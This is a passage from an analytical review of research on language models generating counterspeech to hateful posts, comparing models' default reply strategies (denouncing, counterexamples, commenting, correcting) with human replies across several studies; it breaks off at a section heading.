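# Default strategies of language models in counterspeech, and how instructions and examples change them

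## What counterspeech is and what counts as a default strategy

Counterspeech is a reply that opposes hateful speech by challenging, correcting or condemning it. Its supporters prefer it to deleting posts or suspending accounts because it leaves everyone free to speak. Good replies take time to write, and constantly reading hateful posts wears down the people who answer them, so researchers have turned to language models to draft replies.

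Someone responding to a hateful post can call it hateful, correct a fact in it, ask a question or give a counterexample. Each of these is a counterspeech strategy. When a user asks a model for counterspeech without naming a strategy, the strategy or mix of strategies it uses most often is its default. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, noted that models without specific directions tended towards general strategies such as denouncing, commenting and correcting. Whether that is a failing depends partly on whom the replies are for and partly on what the models can write when asked for something else.

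### Who writes it, and for whom

Definitions of counterspeech differ on borderline cases, and The Future of Free Speech's *a toolkit on using counterspeech to tackle online hate speech* presents several. The Dangerous Speech Project, a research group that studies speech likely to lead to violence, defines it as "any direct response to hateful or harmful speech that seeks to undermine it". Under this definition, a reply under a misogynist post is counterspeech, while a feminist essay that doesn't respond to a particular post is a counternarrative. Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, counts both as counterspeech.

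Some organisations define counterspeech as civil, but most do not require civility. In *Thou Shalt Not Hate*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2018) collected 6,898 YouTube comments that opposed hateful videos and labelled 2,741 of them hostile. Requiring civility would exclude about two in five of these comments, and so would change any comparison between people and language models, which are politer.

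Many counterspeakers are volunteers who work alone (Buerger and Wright, *Counterspeech*, 2021), but others organise. The largest network, #iamhere, began in Sweden in 2016 and has more than 150,000 members in 17 countries. Its administrators pick out hateful comments under news articles on Facebook. Members then post factual replies and "like" one another's, which moves those replies up the page and the hateful comments down. By contrast, the German journalist Hasnain Kazim answered hundreds of pieces of hate mail by himself, often with jokes. Charity staff and paid crowd workers have also written replies for research datasets. More recently, the writer may be a chatbot, and *Echoes of Norms* (2026) studies how counterspeech from chatbots affects bystanders in online communities.

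Most counterspeakers reply to hateful posts to reach spectators rather than the author. The vast majority of the dozens interviewed for the Dangerous Speech Project's *Goals of Counterspeech* had this aim, and *Why They Do It*, which draws on over 50 interviews (quite possibly many of the same ones), describes it as almost universal. They do so because spectators outnumber authors, tend to hold milder views, and keep arriving long after the exchange has ended. Other counterspeakers write for the people under attack, to show them that they are not alone. Some try to change the author's mind, and occasionally succeed. Megan Phelps-Roper ran a Twitter account that spread the Westboro Baptist Church's hatred of gay people, and left the church after strangers on Twitter had slowly, and often kindly, led her to doubt it.

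In *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, Benesch, Ruths and colleagues recognise two kinds of success. In the first, the person being answered apologises, retracts the statement or deletes the tweet. In the second, the audience changes its view of what is acceptable. This shift is harder to observe, though a long exchange that stays civil, or a stranger who joins in, may be a sign of it. The researchers suspected that effects on audiences mattered more, but they concentrated on the people being answered, who are easier to study.

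The right counterspeech strategy depends on the intended reader. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) pairs facts and empathy with attempts to change the mind of a hateful post's author, and denouncing with support for the people attacked. It also includes denouncing among the strategies it suggests for bystanders. A denunciation under a sexist post can therefore be useful because it shows a woman reading it that somebody objects, even though it gives the post's author no reason to reconsider.

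### Three ways of sorting replies

Most studies start from a list that Susan Benesch and colleagues drew up after watching people answer hateful tweets between 2014 and 2016. Here it is, with an invented reply to the stereotype "women are shallow" wherever one fits:

- *Presenting facts*: correcting a misstatement. "There is no evidence that women think less deeply than men."
- *Pointing out hypocrisy*, or a contradiction in what the author says. "You posted this under a photo of your own abs."
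- *Warning of consequences*, online or off. "Your boss can read this."
- *Affiliation*: building a bond with the author or with the group under attack. "I've had some terrible dates too, but no."
- *Denouncing*: expressing general disapproval of the message without engaging its content. "This is sexist. Take it down."
- *Humour*, including sarcasm. "Deep."
- *Tone*: the manner of the reply, anywhere from kind to abusive.

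The list appears in the literature with seven or eight entries because some versions add the use of images. Later researchers made other changes. Mathew and colleagues split tone into *positive tone* and *hostile language*, reasoning that kindness may calm a conversation and abuse is unlikely to. A later dataset added *counter-questions* ("How many women did you ask?"). Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025) use nine similar labels in *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, and *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) describes versions for Hindi, Bengali and Indian English. These changes affect which defaults can be identified. The dataset *CrowdCounter* (2024) leaves out the category for facts because its makers doubted that factual replies work, so it has no label for the default of a model that mostly corrects facts, which would be obvious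 on Mathew's list.

The list also mixes a reply's content with its tone, so a polite correction gets two labels. Mathew and colleagues assigned 9,119 labels to their 6,898 comments. *Dialogues of Dissent* (2025) has a simpler scheme that sorts replies by whether they address the person who wrote the hateful message, the group it attacks or the message's substance.

None of these labels reveals whether a reply deals with the belief behind the post. Mun, Vianna and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Denouncing Hate*, built a second scheme around that belief, the implied stereotype. "Women are shallow" is their example, and the post they took it from never uses the word: its author sneers at how women get ready for photographs. They write every stereotype in one form:

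GROUP + relation + QUALITY

Here the group is "women", the relation is "are" and the quality is "shallow". Linguists and philosophers call such sentences generics. A generic is hard to refute because it does not specify how many members of the group it covers. A believer can dismiss one thoughtful woman as an exception. Mun and colleagues define six strategies, most of them by the part of the sentence that the reply changes. In the table, Alt(...) means a relevant alternative, and x is a particular member of the group or a precisely defined subgroup. The replies are adapted from theirs or invented along similar lines.

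| Strategy | What the reply does | Reply to "women are shallow" |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate groups | Alt(GROUP) + relation + QUALITY | "Plenty of men are shallow too." |
| Alternate qualities | GROUP + relation + Alt(QUALITY) | "Many women are thoughtful and profound." |
| Counterexamples | x + relation + Alt(QUALITY), or x + not relation + QUALITY | "Simone de Beauvoir was not shallow." |
| External factors | Gives an outside cause for the stereotype | "People believe this because of a long history of sexism." |
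| Broadening | All people + relation + QUALITY or Alt(QUALITY) | "Everyone is shallow about some things and serious about others." |
| General denouncing | Passes a negative judgement on the statement | "That is a hurtful generalisation." |

An alternative group or quality has to be relevant to the stereotype. Men are a relevant alternative to women because the two groups differ by gender, and "profound", unlike "fun", directly contradicts "shallow". A counterexample has to name a specific subgroup, such as "my gay friends"; "most Muslims" is too general to count.

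The rows differ in how much they depend on the particular stereotype. If the stereotype were "lawyers are dishonest", the denunciation could stay as it is, but the counterexample would have to be replaced with an honest lawyer. Mun and colleagues therefore call strategies like the counterexample specific and those like the denunciation general. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) still uses the underlying idea. It breaks a hateful message into its implied statement, the scope of its generalisation and the trait it targets, and gives these to models before they write.

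The third scheme comes from linguistics. A discourse relation is the link between two stretches of text, as when a second sentence explains the first or contrasts with it. Segmented Discourse Representation Theory describes how these links give a conversation its meaning. Hassan and Alikhani (2023), in *DisCGen*, considered this theory and two others, chose it as the closest fit, and adapted ten of its relations while labelling 250 pairs of hateful comments and replies from Reddit. The replies below are again invented.

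| Relation | The reply... | Reply to "women are shallow" |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | signals understanding, without agreeing | "I can see those photos annoy you." |
| Clarification question | asks what the post means | "What do you mean by shallow?" |
| Comment | gives an opinion or evaluation of the post | "What an ugly thing to say." |
| Correction | corrects a claim or argument in it | "No, women are no shallower than men." |
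| Contrast | sets a contrasting argument against it | "Yet you call men who pose at the gym disciplined." |
| Elaboration | widens the scene that the post describes | "A photo is a few seconds of anyone's day." |
| Probing question | asks for more information | "Which women do you know well?" |
| Explanation | explains a situation in the post | "People pose because the apps reward it." |
| Parallel | draws a likeness to some outside case | "People used to say this about young men and cars." |
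| Result | connects the post to its consequences | "Girls who keep hearing this stop speaking up." |

Hassan and Alikhani asked annotators to choose the single relation that fitted best, whereas the other two schemes allow several labels per reply. Having to choose one label made some decisions difficult. The annotators disagreed mainly over pairs of relations that occur together, such as Comment and Correction.

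The schemes' categories do not match exactly. "That is a hurtful generalisation" is denouncing on the first list, general denouncing on the second and most naturally a Comment on the third. But Comment is a wider category. "I've always found the women in my family deeper than the men" is an opinion about the post's claim, and so arguably a Comment, but it is not a denunciation. Correction is wider still, because a well-chosen counterexample also counts as a correction. Models that are found to mostly comment and correct may therefore still be making many specific arguments, and this finding cannot simply be added to a finding that models denounce.

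### Kinds of prompt

A default strategy can only be defined relative to a prompt, the text that a user gives the model. A neutral prompt requests counterspeech, names no strategy and shows no examples. Mun and colleagues told GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, that it was helping people respond to harmful posts, and then asked how to respond to a given post. They left out strategy definitions to avoid steering the result. Lin and colleagues have a similar condition called "vanilla". A prompt that describes the post as harmful is not fully neutral, because it already includes a judgement of the post.

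A zero-shot prompt contains no example replies, while a few-shot prompt contains a few example posts with their replies. A strategy instruction is the part of a prompt that names or defines the strategy the reply should use. Examples and instructions can vary independently. Lin and colleagues named strategies such as "counter question" in both zero-shot and few-shot prompts, so a zero-shot prompt can still favor a particular strategy.

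Hassan and Alikhani's two arrangements show that a label can matter a great deal. In both, the model (a version of GPT-3) saw examples marked with their discourse relations. In one, the model had to pick the relation for the new post, and in the other, the prompt supplied it.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

For any fixed prompt, the probability of a particular reply to a post splits into two factors:

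P(reply | post) = Σₛ P(s | post) × P(reply | post, s)

The sum runs over strategies s. The first factor, P(s | post), is the share of replies that would use strategy s if the model were given the same post many times. The second, P(reply | post, s), is the distribution of the model's replies when it uses s. This is the law of total probability, which also holds for human writers. It does not imply that a model selects a strategy before composing a reply, so "choice" here means only how often the model uses a strategy.

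Because replies mix strategies, s has to stand for a combination. Six strategies, each present or absent, give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Mun and colleagues counted an average of 3.56 strategies per comment on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, and 4.05 per reply from GPT-4. The shares for the separate strategies therefore add up to far more than 100%.

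A default is a P(s | post) that is concentrated on the same few strategies across many posts. A single post can't establish one, because a model that answered every claim about crime with figures and every claim about women's character with counterexamples would look concentrated on any one post, even though it was adapting its strategy to the post. People also have defaults. Bonaldi and colleagues note that plain denouncing can make up a large share of the replies crowd workers write.

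The two factors matter because very different models can produce the same poor results. Suppose one model offers a counterexample in 10 of every 100 replies, and 8 of those 10 are sound. Another offers one in 80 of every 100, and 8 of those 80 are sound. Both offer sound counterexamples in 8% of replies (0.10 × 0.80 and 0.80 × 0.10), but the first model can write sound counterexamples and seldom offers any, while most of the second model's many counterexamples are wrong.

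A strategy instruction lets a user separate how often a model uses a strategy from how well it uses it. Asking for a counterexample pushes P(s | post) towards 1, to the extent that the model complies, so the user can judge the quality of the counterexamples directly. The separation is imperfect because the instruction may also change how the model writes a counterexample. In addition, a model without the instruction may offer counterexamples only on posts where one is easy to find, in which case the ones it writes on request will look worse than the ones it writes by default.

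## Denouncing in replies written without a named strategy

The claim that language models denounce by default rests largely on one experiment. In their survey, Bonaldi and colleagues cited two papers for the claim that models tend towards general strategies. One was *DisCGen*, whose discourse relations do not include denouncing. The other was a December 2023 study by Mun and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 and a much smaller model. Both models are now out of date, and even for them the results support a narrower claim than the survey suggests.

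### Two models and two sets of posts

To compare models with people, Mun and colleagues needed posts that conveyed a stereotype and already had replies. Their main source was ChangeMyView, where people can award a delta to a comment that changed their mind. The researchers collected direct replies, with and without deltas, to posts from 2013 to 2022. GPT-4 then picked out the posts that were harmful to a demographic group and stated the stereotype behind each one, which left 1,586 posts with 5,191 comments. Three experts checked this step and judged about 99% of the results correct.

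The other source was Multitarget-CONAN, a dataset of invented hateful posts with replies. Staff at non-governmental organisations wrote the first 880 pairs, a language model drafted thousands more, and the staff corrected the drafts. One post, which Bonaldi and colleagues reproduce, calls women childlike and blames them for ruining "our once great patriarchal civilizations". The reply objects that many men are soft and emotional too, and that rigid ideas about gender oppress both sexes. Mun and colleagues used 876 of the posts and 1,000 of the replies. They treated the replies as human-written, although more than four-fifths of the full dataset began as machine drafts.

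GPT-4 received the neutral prompt described earlier, which ended with the question "How should I respond to a post that says" followed by the post. The researchers kept the prompt plain to imitate a user with no expertise. The smaller model was Stanford's Alpaca, with 7 billion parameters. Its prompt also mentioned helping people respond to harmful posts, but the instruction that followed was to "generate a response to the following input". Some of the difference between the two models may therefore come from the prompts' wording.

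GPT-4 also labelled the replies. For each one, it answered six yes-or-no questions, one for each strategy in the implied-stereotype scheme, and quoted the words that justified each yes. Its labels matched the experts' least well on general denouncing, so the figures for that strategy are approximate.

On ChangeMyView, GPT-4 denounced in 55.6% of its replies, while people denounced in 32.6% of the comments that won a delta and 36.1% of those that did not. People gave counterexamples more often than GPT-4 did, in 43.6% of the comments that won a delta compared with 31.5% of GPT-4's replies. Alpaca denounced in 32.3% of its replies and gave counterexamples in 11.4%.

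The gap in denouncing was wider on Multitarget-CONAN, where the rate was 96.9% for the models and 48.3% for the dataset's own replies. Mun and colleagues attribute the 96.9% to "machine-generated responses" without naming a model. But they report that GPT-4 used every strategy more than Alpaca did, so GPT-4's figure must be at least that high.

In one ChangeMyView thread, for example, the poster claimed that 98% of gay men prefer casual relationships to commitment, and admitted that this was an impression from personal experience. A commenter who won a delta mentioned two close gay friends, both in long monogamous relationships, and added that anyone who meets gay men in bars will mostly meet the ones looking for casual sex. GPT-4 wrote that it was important not to generalise, that the 98% figure could "perpetuate harmful stereotypes", and that everyone's choices deserved respect. It offered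 no gay man or couple as a counterexample, but it did make the fair and specific objection that the poster had no data behind the figure.

### Denouncing as one move among several

On ChangeMyView, Alpaca denounced about as often as people did, but it seldom gave a counterexample, and people did so more often. Summarizing these results as "models denounce and people give counterexamples" is therefore only half right for Alpaca.

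GPT-4 denounced more often than people did, but it also used nearly every other strategy more often. The exceptions on ChangeMyView were counterexamples and alternate groups, the latter appearing in 56.6% of GPT-4's replies and 61.4% of people's comments. GPT-4's replies there still averaged about half a strategy more than people's comments, while Alpaca's averaged only 2.30 strategies in total. Subtracting the known figures from the totals shows that alternate qualities, external factors and broadening each appeared, on average, in 87% of GPT-4's replies and 73% of people's comments. On Multitarget-CONAN, GPT-4 averaged 4.24 strategies per reply, Alpaca 2.91 and the dataset's own replies 1.87.

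A reply that uses more strategies is more likely to include any particular one. To adjust roughly for this, the last column of this table divides the percentage of replies that denounce by the average number of strategies per reply, using figures from Mun and colleagues. This gives denouncing as a share of all the strategies used. The row for people on ChangeMyView covers all comments, with and without deltas.

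| Replies | Replies that denounce | Strategies per reply | Denouncing as a share of all strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView, people | 34.3% | 3.56 | 9.6% |
| ChangeMyView, GPT-4 | 55.6% | 4.05 | 13.7% |
| ChangeMyView, Alpaca | 32.3% | 2.30 | 14.0% |
| Multitarget-CONAN, dataset's replies | 48.3% | 1.87 | 25.8% |
| Multitarget-CONAN, GPT-4 | 96.9% or more | 4.24 | 22.9% to 23.6% |

On ChangeMyView, GPT-4 still leans towards denouncing after this adjustment, but by less. Alpaca denounced as often as people in the raw count but used far fewer other strategies, so its adjusted result is similar to GPT-4's. On Multitarget-CONAN, the difference disappears. GPT-4 denounced twice as often as the dataset's replies but used more than twice as many strategies overall, so denouncing made up a slightly smaller share of the strategies it used.

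The same division makes the shortage of counterexamples on ChangeMyView look worse. Counterexamples account for 11.9% of the strategies in people's comments, 7.8% in GPT-4's replies and 5.0% in Alpaca's. So for that forum, the evidence that models gave too few counterexamples is stronger than the evidence that they denounced too much.

The adjustment is crude and can overcorrect. The labeller counts denouncing at most once per reply, so a writer who denounces every time can lower denouncing's share by adding other arguments. The 96.9% figure is the relevant one for readers who dislike being scolded, because they will notice the scolding however many arguments follow it.

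Still, GPT-4 combined denouncing with argument. In the samples that Mun and colleagues read closely, from both people and models, denouncing tended to come at the start or end of a reply, often supported by counterexamples or external factors. The researchers did not check whether the models used the strategies correctly, so their results do not show how good GPT-4's arguments were. In the thread about gay men, GPT-4 as labeller counted its own plea to "promote understanding" as broadening, but the researchers noted that the plea only sets a tone and does not counter the stereotype. Some of the 4.05 strategies per reply probably don't counter a stereotype either.

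The researchers also did not hold length constant. They describe the Multitarget-CONAN replies as short comments, but they let GPT-4 write up to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, and did not ask it to be brief. A fairer comparison would have given GPT-4 the same number of words as the human writers.

### Which people, and which posts

The two human baselines differ from each other about as much as GPT-4 differs from people on ChangeMyView. Denouncing appeared in 34.3% of people's ChangeMyView comments and 48.3% of the Multitarget-CONAN replies, while counterexamples appeared in 42.3% and 12.6%, respectively. GPT-4 used all six strategies, including counterexamples, more often than they appeared in the Multitarget-CONAN replies, so the finding that models give fewer counterexamples than people holds only on ChangeMyView.

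Mun and colleagues attribute this to the purpose of the replies. On ChangeMyView, the author of a post invites counterarguments, and commenters write at length and earn a delta if they change the author's mind. The Multitarget-CONAN staff wrote short answers to open hatred, with no particular reason to expect its author to reconsider. A model that receives only the post has to infer which situation applies. If it infers that the post is plain abuse, denouncing it is reasonable.

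How often GPT-4 denounced seems to have depended on the kind of post. Its rate of denouncing was at least 41 percentage points higher on Multitarget-CONAN than on ChangeMyView, while the rate for the human baselines was 14 points higher. On ChangeMyView, GPT-4 also denounced more when the stereotype was about race or ethnicity, appearance or religion. These topics were a minority there. Among the comments that won a delta, 42.5% concerned gender identity, 10.9% race or ethnicity and 4.8% religion. A forum with more posts about race and religion would presumably have produced an average above 55.6%.

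*CrowdCounter* removed slur-heavy posts with fewer than ten other words before asking anyone to reply, partly because such posts "can be easily countered using template-based denouncing strategies". A model would probably denounce nearly all of the removed posts, and so would most people. How often GPT-4 denounced by default in 2023 also depended on the post, ranging from a little over half of replies to civil but prejudiced opinions to almost all replies to overt hatred.

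### Which replies people found convincing

Mun and colleagues also asked crowd workers which strategies convinced them. They chose ten common stereotypes, each about a different group, and wrote six short replies to each, one per strategy. Workers saw a post, the stereotype it implied and the six replies in random order, then picked the most convincing reply and the second most convincing. The researchers asked them to imagine being a content moderator and fact-checker.

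Workers most often chose broadening as the most convincing reply and least often chose general denouncing. When the researchers combined first and second choices, alternate qualities ranked first, followed by broadening, counterexamples and external factors. Workers picked alternate qualities (such as "many women are profound") about twice as often as alternate groups (such as "many men are shallow").

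The researchers concluded that people prefer specific strategies, but broadening fits this conclusion poorly. A broadening reply such as "Everyone is shallow about some things" requires hardly more thought about women than a denouncing reply such as "that is a hurtful generalisation". The researchers themselves observed that broadening and denouncing require the least reasoning about the stereotype, yet broadening was the most popular first choice and denouncing came last. Workers therefore can't have disliked denouncing for being general.

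The wording of the replies suggests a simpler explanation. In the set about shallow women, five of the six replies begin by calling the stereotype inaccurate and then give a reason. The denouncing reply calls it inaccurate and hurtful but gives no reason. Workers were choosing in the role of fact-checkers, who are supposed to want reasons, so it is unsurprising that they did not prefer the denouncing reply.

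Preferences also varied with the stereotype. For example, no worker chose broadening for the stereotype about feminists. Each strategy had only one reply per stereotype, so it is impossible to tell whether workers objected to the strategy or to an awkward sentence in the reply.

The deltas on ChangeMyView are weakly consistent with the workers' choices. Denouncing was less common in comments that won a delta than in those that didn't, and broadening was more common, at 68.8% against 64.1%. Both differences are statistically significant but small, and people who denounce may also write worse comments in other respects.

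We can't infer much about GPT-4's usual reply from either result, because the workers judged one strategy at a time and GPT-4 typically combined four. The user study also did not test whether an argument becomes less convincing when a denunciation comes before it.

### Vague replies from ChatGPT and Llama 2

Other researchers in 2023 and 2024 found that models wrote generic counterspeech, though the studies did not count strategies. Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2023), in *What Makes Good Counterspeech?*, gave ChatGPT 60 hateful tweets about race, immigration, Muslims and Jews. Their prompt asked only for counterspeech of fewer than 40 words. For comparison, they had two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, identify the group under attack and the tweet's implied message, and inserted the answers into fixed reply templates. Twenty-nine people read mocked-up screenshots of all the tweets and replies.

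Participants preferred ChatGPT's reply most often, 40.9% of the time, against 35.1% for GPT-3 and 16.8% for GPT-2. In the remaining cases they liked none of the three. But they thought ChatGPT had mentioned the right target in only 62.8% of cases, compared with 90.7% for GPT-3. The prompt had not asked ChatGPT to name a target, so this is not exactly an error, but it suggests the replies were only loosely tied to the tweets.

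Zheng and colleagues also measured how many words the replies had in common. ChatGPT's replies resembled one another more than the tweets did, and its replies about immigration were roughly as similar to those on the other three topics as they were to each other. The 40-word limit may have increased this similarity by leaving little room for detail, but it rules out long replies that touch on everything as the cause.

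One of the study's examples shows that a denunciation need not be vague. A tweet complained that the English Defence League, a far-right group, had gone after Muslims while sparing Black people, who were "just as bad". ChatGPT responded with a call to reject hate, work towards understanding and build inclusive societies. Only 6 of the 29 participants preferred its reply. Thirteen preferred the GPT-2 reply, which stated that the tweet suggested Muslims were violent and that this was racist, offensive and wrong. This denunciation is formulaic, but it names the people under attack and the claim about them. GPT-3 misidentified the target and ended up defending the English Defence League against hate speech. Participants who left comments asked for direct replies instead of platitudes. One praised ChatGPT's reply to a different tweet as "clear and sharp" in denouncing hate speech.

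In a larger comparison, *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, to generate replies to hateful Reddit posts in four ways, one of which was simply to prompt the model for counterspeech. The study compared these with 14,973 replies from Reddit users and 14,208 from paid crowd workers. Two research assistants could tell the prompted replies from human ones about 96% of the time, helped by stock phrases such as "It's understandable that". Across all four methods, the model's replies were somewhat more polite than people's, averaging 2.37 against 2.14 on a scale from 0 to 7.

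The assistants then rated how specifically each reply addressed its post, on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 2's replies from the plain prompt typically scored 3. Reddit users' replies covered the whole scale, but many scored 4 or 5. The crowd workers, who were paid to write replies, had a median of 2.5, so Llama 2 was, if anything, more specific than they were. One typical reply of theirs was "Use of such language or words is not acceptable", which is pure denouncing and would fit under almost any hateful post. Replies like this were so formulaic that they made it harder for the assistants to tell which replies a machine had written.

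Song and colleagues noticed that the models often criticised a word and ignored what its author meant by it, which does look like misplaced denouncing. For instance, when a post used a term for mental disability as a general insult, the reply might explain that describing disabled people in this way "does not promote understanding", even though nobody in the conversation had been talking about disabled people.

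Both comparisons fit the pattern on ChangeMyView and Multitarget-CONAN. The models' replies look generic beside those of volunteers who chose to answer a particular post, and much less so beside those of people who answer posts as a task. The comparisons also suggest that "denouncing" is too narrow a name for the habit. ChatGPT's call for inclusive societies barely denounces anybody but, like GPT-4's denunciations, it could go under a different post with little or no editing.

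### Newer models

The only later count of strategies under a neutral prompt appears to be the one that Lin and colleagues published in 2025, and it covers GPT-4 again. They gave the model offensive comments that people had posted on Twitter about news articles and asked for counterspeech with no further instructions. Crowd workers labelled the results with nine strategies based on Benesch's list. Here are the main differences from the replies that people had posted:

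| Strategy | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 12.9% | 20.2% |
| Pointing out hypocrisy | 18.1% | 16.1% |
| Presenting facts | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Denouncing | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| Humour and sarcasm | 16.8% | 8.6% |
| Warning of consequences | 3.5% | 7.9% |
| Hostile language | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Counter-questions | 8.9% | 3.3% |

Each column adds up to about 100% when affiliation and a category for other strategies are included, so the figures can be compared with the shares in the last column of the earlier table, but not with the 55.6%. On that comparison, both studies found that GPT-4 denounced somewhat more than people. But the difference here is only 2.6 points, and denouncing was GPT-4's fourth most common strategy. GPT-4 differed from people most in manner: it was kinder and less hostile, joked half as often and asked far fewer questions.

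Part of the contrast with the 2023 experiment must come from the different labelling schemes. One model-written reply in the later study begins with the reminder that "everyone deserves respect and understanding, regardless of gender". On Benesch's list, this is clearly positive tone. The implied-stereotype scheme has no category for tone, so anyone using it would have to label the same sentence as broadening or denouncing, or leave it unlabelled. The human baseline also changed. Twitter users arguing about the news are ruder and funnier than ChangeMyView members, and more than a third of the strategies they used were hostile language, sarcasm or denouncing.

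No one appears to have published a comparable count for the leading models of 2025 or 2026, so whether they still denounce by default is unknown. Some recent studies include replies that could be labeled by strategy, but they measure other things. In one condition, *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, from September 2026, gives five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters each) a hateful message with no analysis of it. The prompt describes the models as specialists in countering stereotypes and tells them to challenge the message directly, so it is not quite neutral. The researchers had other models score the replies for quality but did not count strategies.

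Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Command R-7B and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, partly on posts from Multitarget-CONAN. They found that the replies were often wordy and suited to readers with a college education. If wordy replies also contain more strategies, as GPT-4's did, these models could denounce in most of their replies even if most of the text did something else. A new count would be of little use unless it reported the number of strategies per reply.

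Research on a related task gives a reason to expect that newer models have defaults of some kind. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) examined what models write to people who want emotional support. A single template, simple enough to write as a few text-matching rules, fitted between 83% and 90% of the models' responses, and between 60% and 83% in a separate sample held back for testing. Where it fitted, it covered at least 81% of the supportive moves in the response. People still liked these responses. Comforting someone differs from opposing them, and the template is not evidence about denouncing in particular. But the study shows that recent models can use the same sequence of moves across many different conversations, and that readers who see one reply at a time may not mind.

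## Commenting and correcting, and the effect of discourse labels

The other experiment behind the survey's claim used an older model and a different set of labels. In 2023, Hassan and Alikhani had GPT-3 answer hateful Reddit comments and found that most of its replies were Comments or Corrections when the prompt didn't mention discourse relations. They then tested whether labelling relations in the prompt would make the replies more varied and less likely to go wrong. The replies became more varied, but it is hard to tell how much the labels contributed. People's replies to the same kind of comment were also mostly Comments and Corrections.

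### The Reddit pairs

Hassan and Alikhani wanted real exchanges, which are hard to find. They collected comments from 14 Reddit forums, including r/politics, r/MensRights and r/ChangeMyView, over six months from June 2021. A classifier trained on the hateful posts in Multitarget-CONAN picked out likely hate speech, which left about 18,000 comments with replies. Annotators read 3,500 of these pairs and found only 152 in which the comment was hateful and the reply countered it. The researchers trained a second classifier on the results and ran it on another 7,000 pairs. It flagged 360, of which the annotators accepted 98.

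Two graduate annotators with a background in linguistics gave each of the 250 pairs one of the ten relations. They had already discarded replies that contained only profanity. They also rewrote some replies to remove swearing and references to the reply's writer, changing as little else as possible. This made the replies more suitable for a model to imitate but less like real Reddit comments. For example, the ChangeMyView commenter who mentioned two close gay friends was giving a counterexample from personal experience, but under this rule the reply could not have described them as the commenter's own friends.

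### Three prompts

Hassan and Alikhani used text-davinci-003, a 2022 version of GPT-3. They chose 50 pairs at random as examples for the prompts and tested the model on the other 200 comments. They compared a baseline with two kinds of labelled prompt, called "free choice" and "assigned" here. In the free-choice condition, the examples were labelled with their relations, and the model had to pick a suitable relation for the new comment before replying. In the assigned condition, the prompt also specified the relation for the new comment. The counts below convert the paper's percentages into replies out of 200, so any of them could be off by one because of rounding.

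| Condition | Relations in the prompt | Replies that failed to counter the comment | Replies that matched the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 12 (6%) | Not applicable |
| Free choice | On the examples only | 8 (4%) | 148 (74%) |
| Assigned | On the examples and the new comment | 4 (2%) | 180 (90%) |

Human judges found no offensive replies in any condition, which Hassan and Alikhani attribute to removing profanity from their data. An automatic classifier flagged 20% of the replies as offensive, but when the researchers checked these, most were harmless replies on sensitive topics or about minority groups.

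The paper does not specify whether the baseline prompt included examples. It mentions the 50 examples without excluding the baseline, but describes the baseline only as an instruction to write counterspeech for a given comment. Hassan and Alikhani offer their code and data on request, which might show whether the baseline prompt had examples.

If the baseline prompt included examples, GPT-3 may have written Comments and Corrections because most of the examples were of those types. The experiment would then show the effect of the labels but not the model's default. If the baseline had no examples, it does show a default, but the labelled prompts added both labels and examples, so either could have produced the variety.

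A later experiment suggests that the examples could account for much of this effect. Lin and colleagues measured how much replies differed from one another in meaning. GPT-3.5 scored 0.658 with a plain prompt, 0.672 when the prompt named a strategy, and 0.791 when it also included five examples. Naming the strategy therefore accounted for only about a tenth of the total gain. But it accounted for most of the gain on a separate measure of novelty, so the labels in Hassan and Alikhani's prompts probably had some effect too.

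### Replies that agreed with the hateful comment

Hassan and Alikhani describe discourse labels as a safeguard against critical failures, which are replies that agree with the comment they should oppose. The evidence is that these failures fell from 12 to 8 and then to 4.

These numbers are small. Taken separately, 12 failures in 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 3.5% to 10%, and 4 in 200 with a rate of about 1% to 5%. But all three conditions answered the same comments, so a fair test would compare two conditions only on comments where one failed and the other succeeded. The paper does not report how many there were. The evidence for the labels is strongest if the baseline also failed on all 4 comments where the assigned condition failed. A gap this large would then arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If the two conditions failed on entirely different comments, the figure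 would be about 8%. The smaller steps, from 12 to 8 and from 8 to 4, could easily be chance however the failures overlapped.

The safeguard looks less general in the paper's own example than in the percentages. A parent had written that school is for reading, writing, maths, history and geography, and that parents should decide when a five-year-old learns about sexuality. The baseline reply began with "Agreed" and added that schools should stick to the basics. The free-choice reply was the same except for one missing word. In the assigned condition, GPT-3 replied that sex education helps children learn about their bodies and protect themselves from abuse.

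In the free-choice condition, GPT-3 had picked Acknowledgment. In the scheme that Hassan and Alikhani adapted, this relation covers both understanding what someone has said and accepting it. They removed acceptance from their definition because counterspeech should not agree with hate speech. GPT-3 evidently used the word in its wider sense, so here it agreed with the hate speech under a label that was meant to prevent such agreement.

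The assigned relation, Explanation, came from the human reply to the same comment, so the prompt gave GPT-3 a hint about how a person had answered it. The model could still have agreed by explaining why parents should decide. But "Agreed" is an odd way to begin an explanation, and the hint may have been enough to steer the model away from it.

It is also debatable whether GPT-3 made a mistake about strategy. The parent's comment names no group and insults nobody. Any hostility is in what it implies about lessons that mention gay or transgender people, so a model that sees only the comment could reasonably read it as an opinion about the curriculum. Hassan and Alikhani found that their first classifier often mistook inoffensive discussion of LGBT people for hate speech. Their annotators removed such cases by hand but kept this one. If the other failures were similar, they may be better evidence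 about which comments deserve opposition than about how well GPT-3 could oppose them.

GPT-4 sometimes failed in the same way. When Lin and colleagues gave it offensive comments and a plain prompt, crowd workers judged that 4.84% of its replies were not counterspeech. That is close to the 6% for GPT-3, although the comments and the judges were different.

### What the match rates measure

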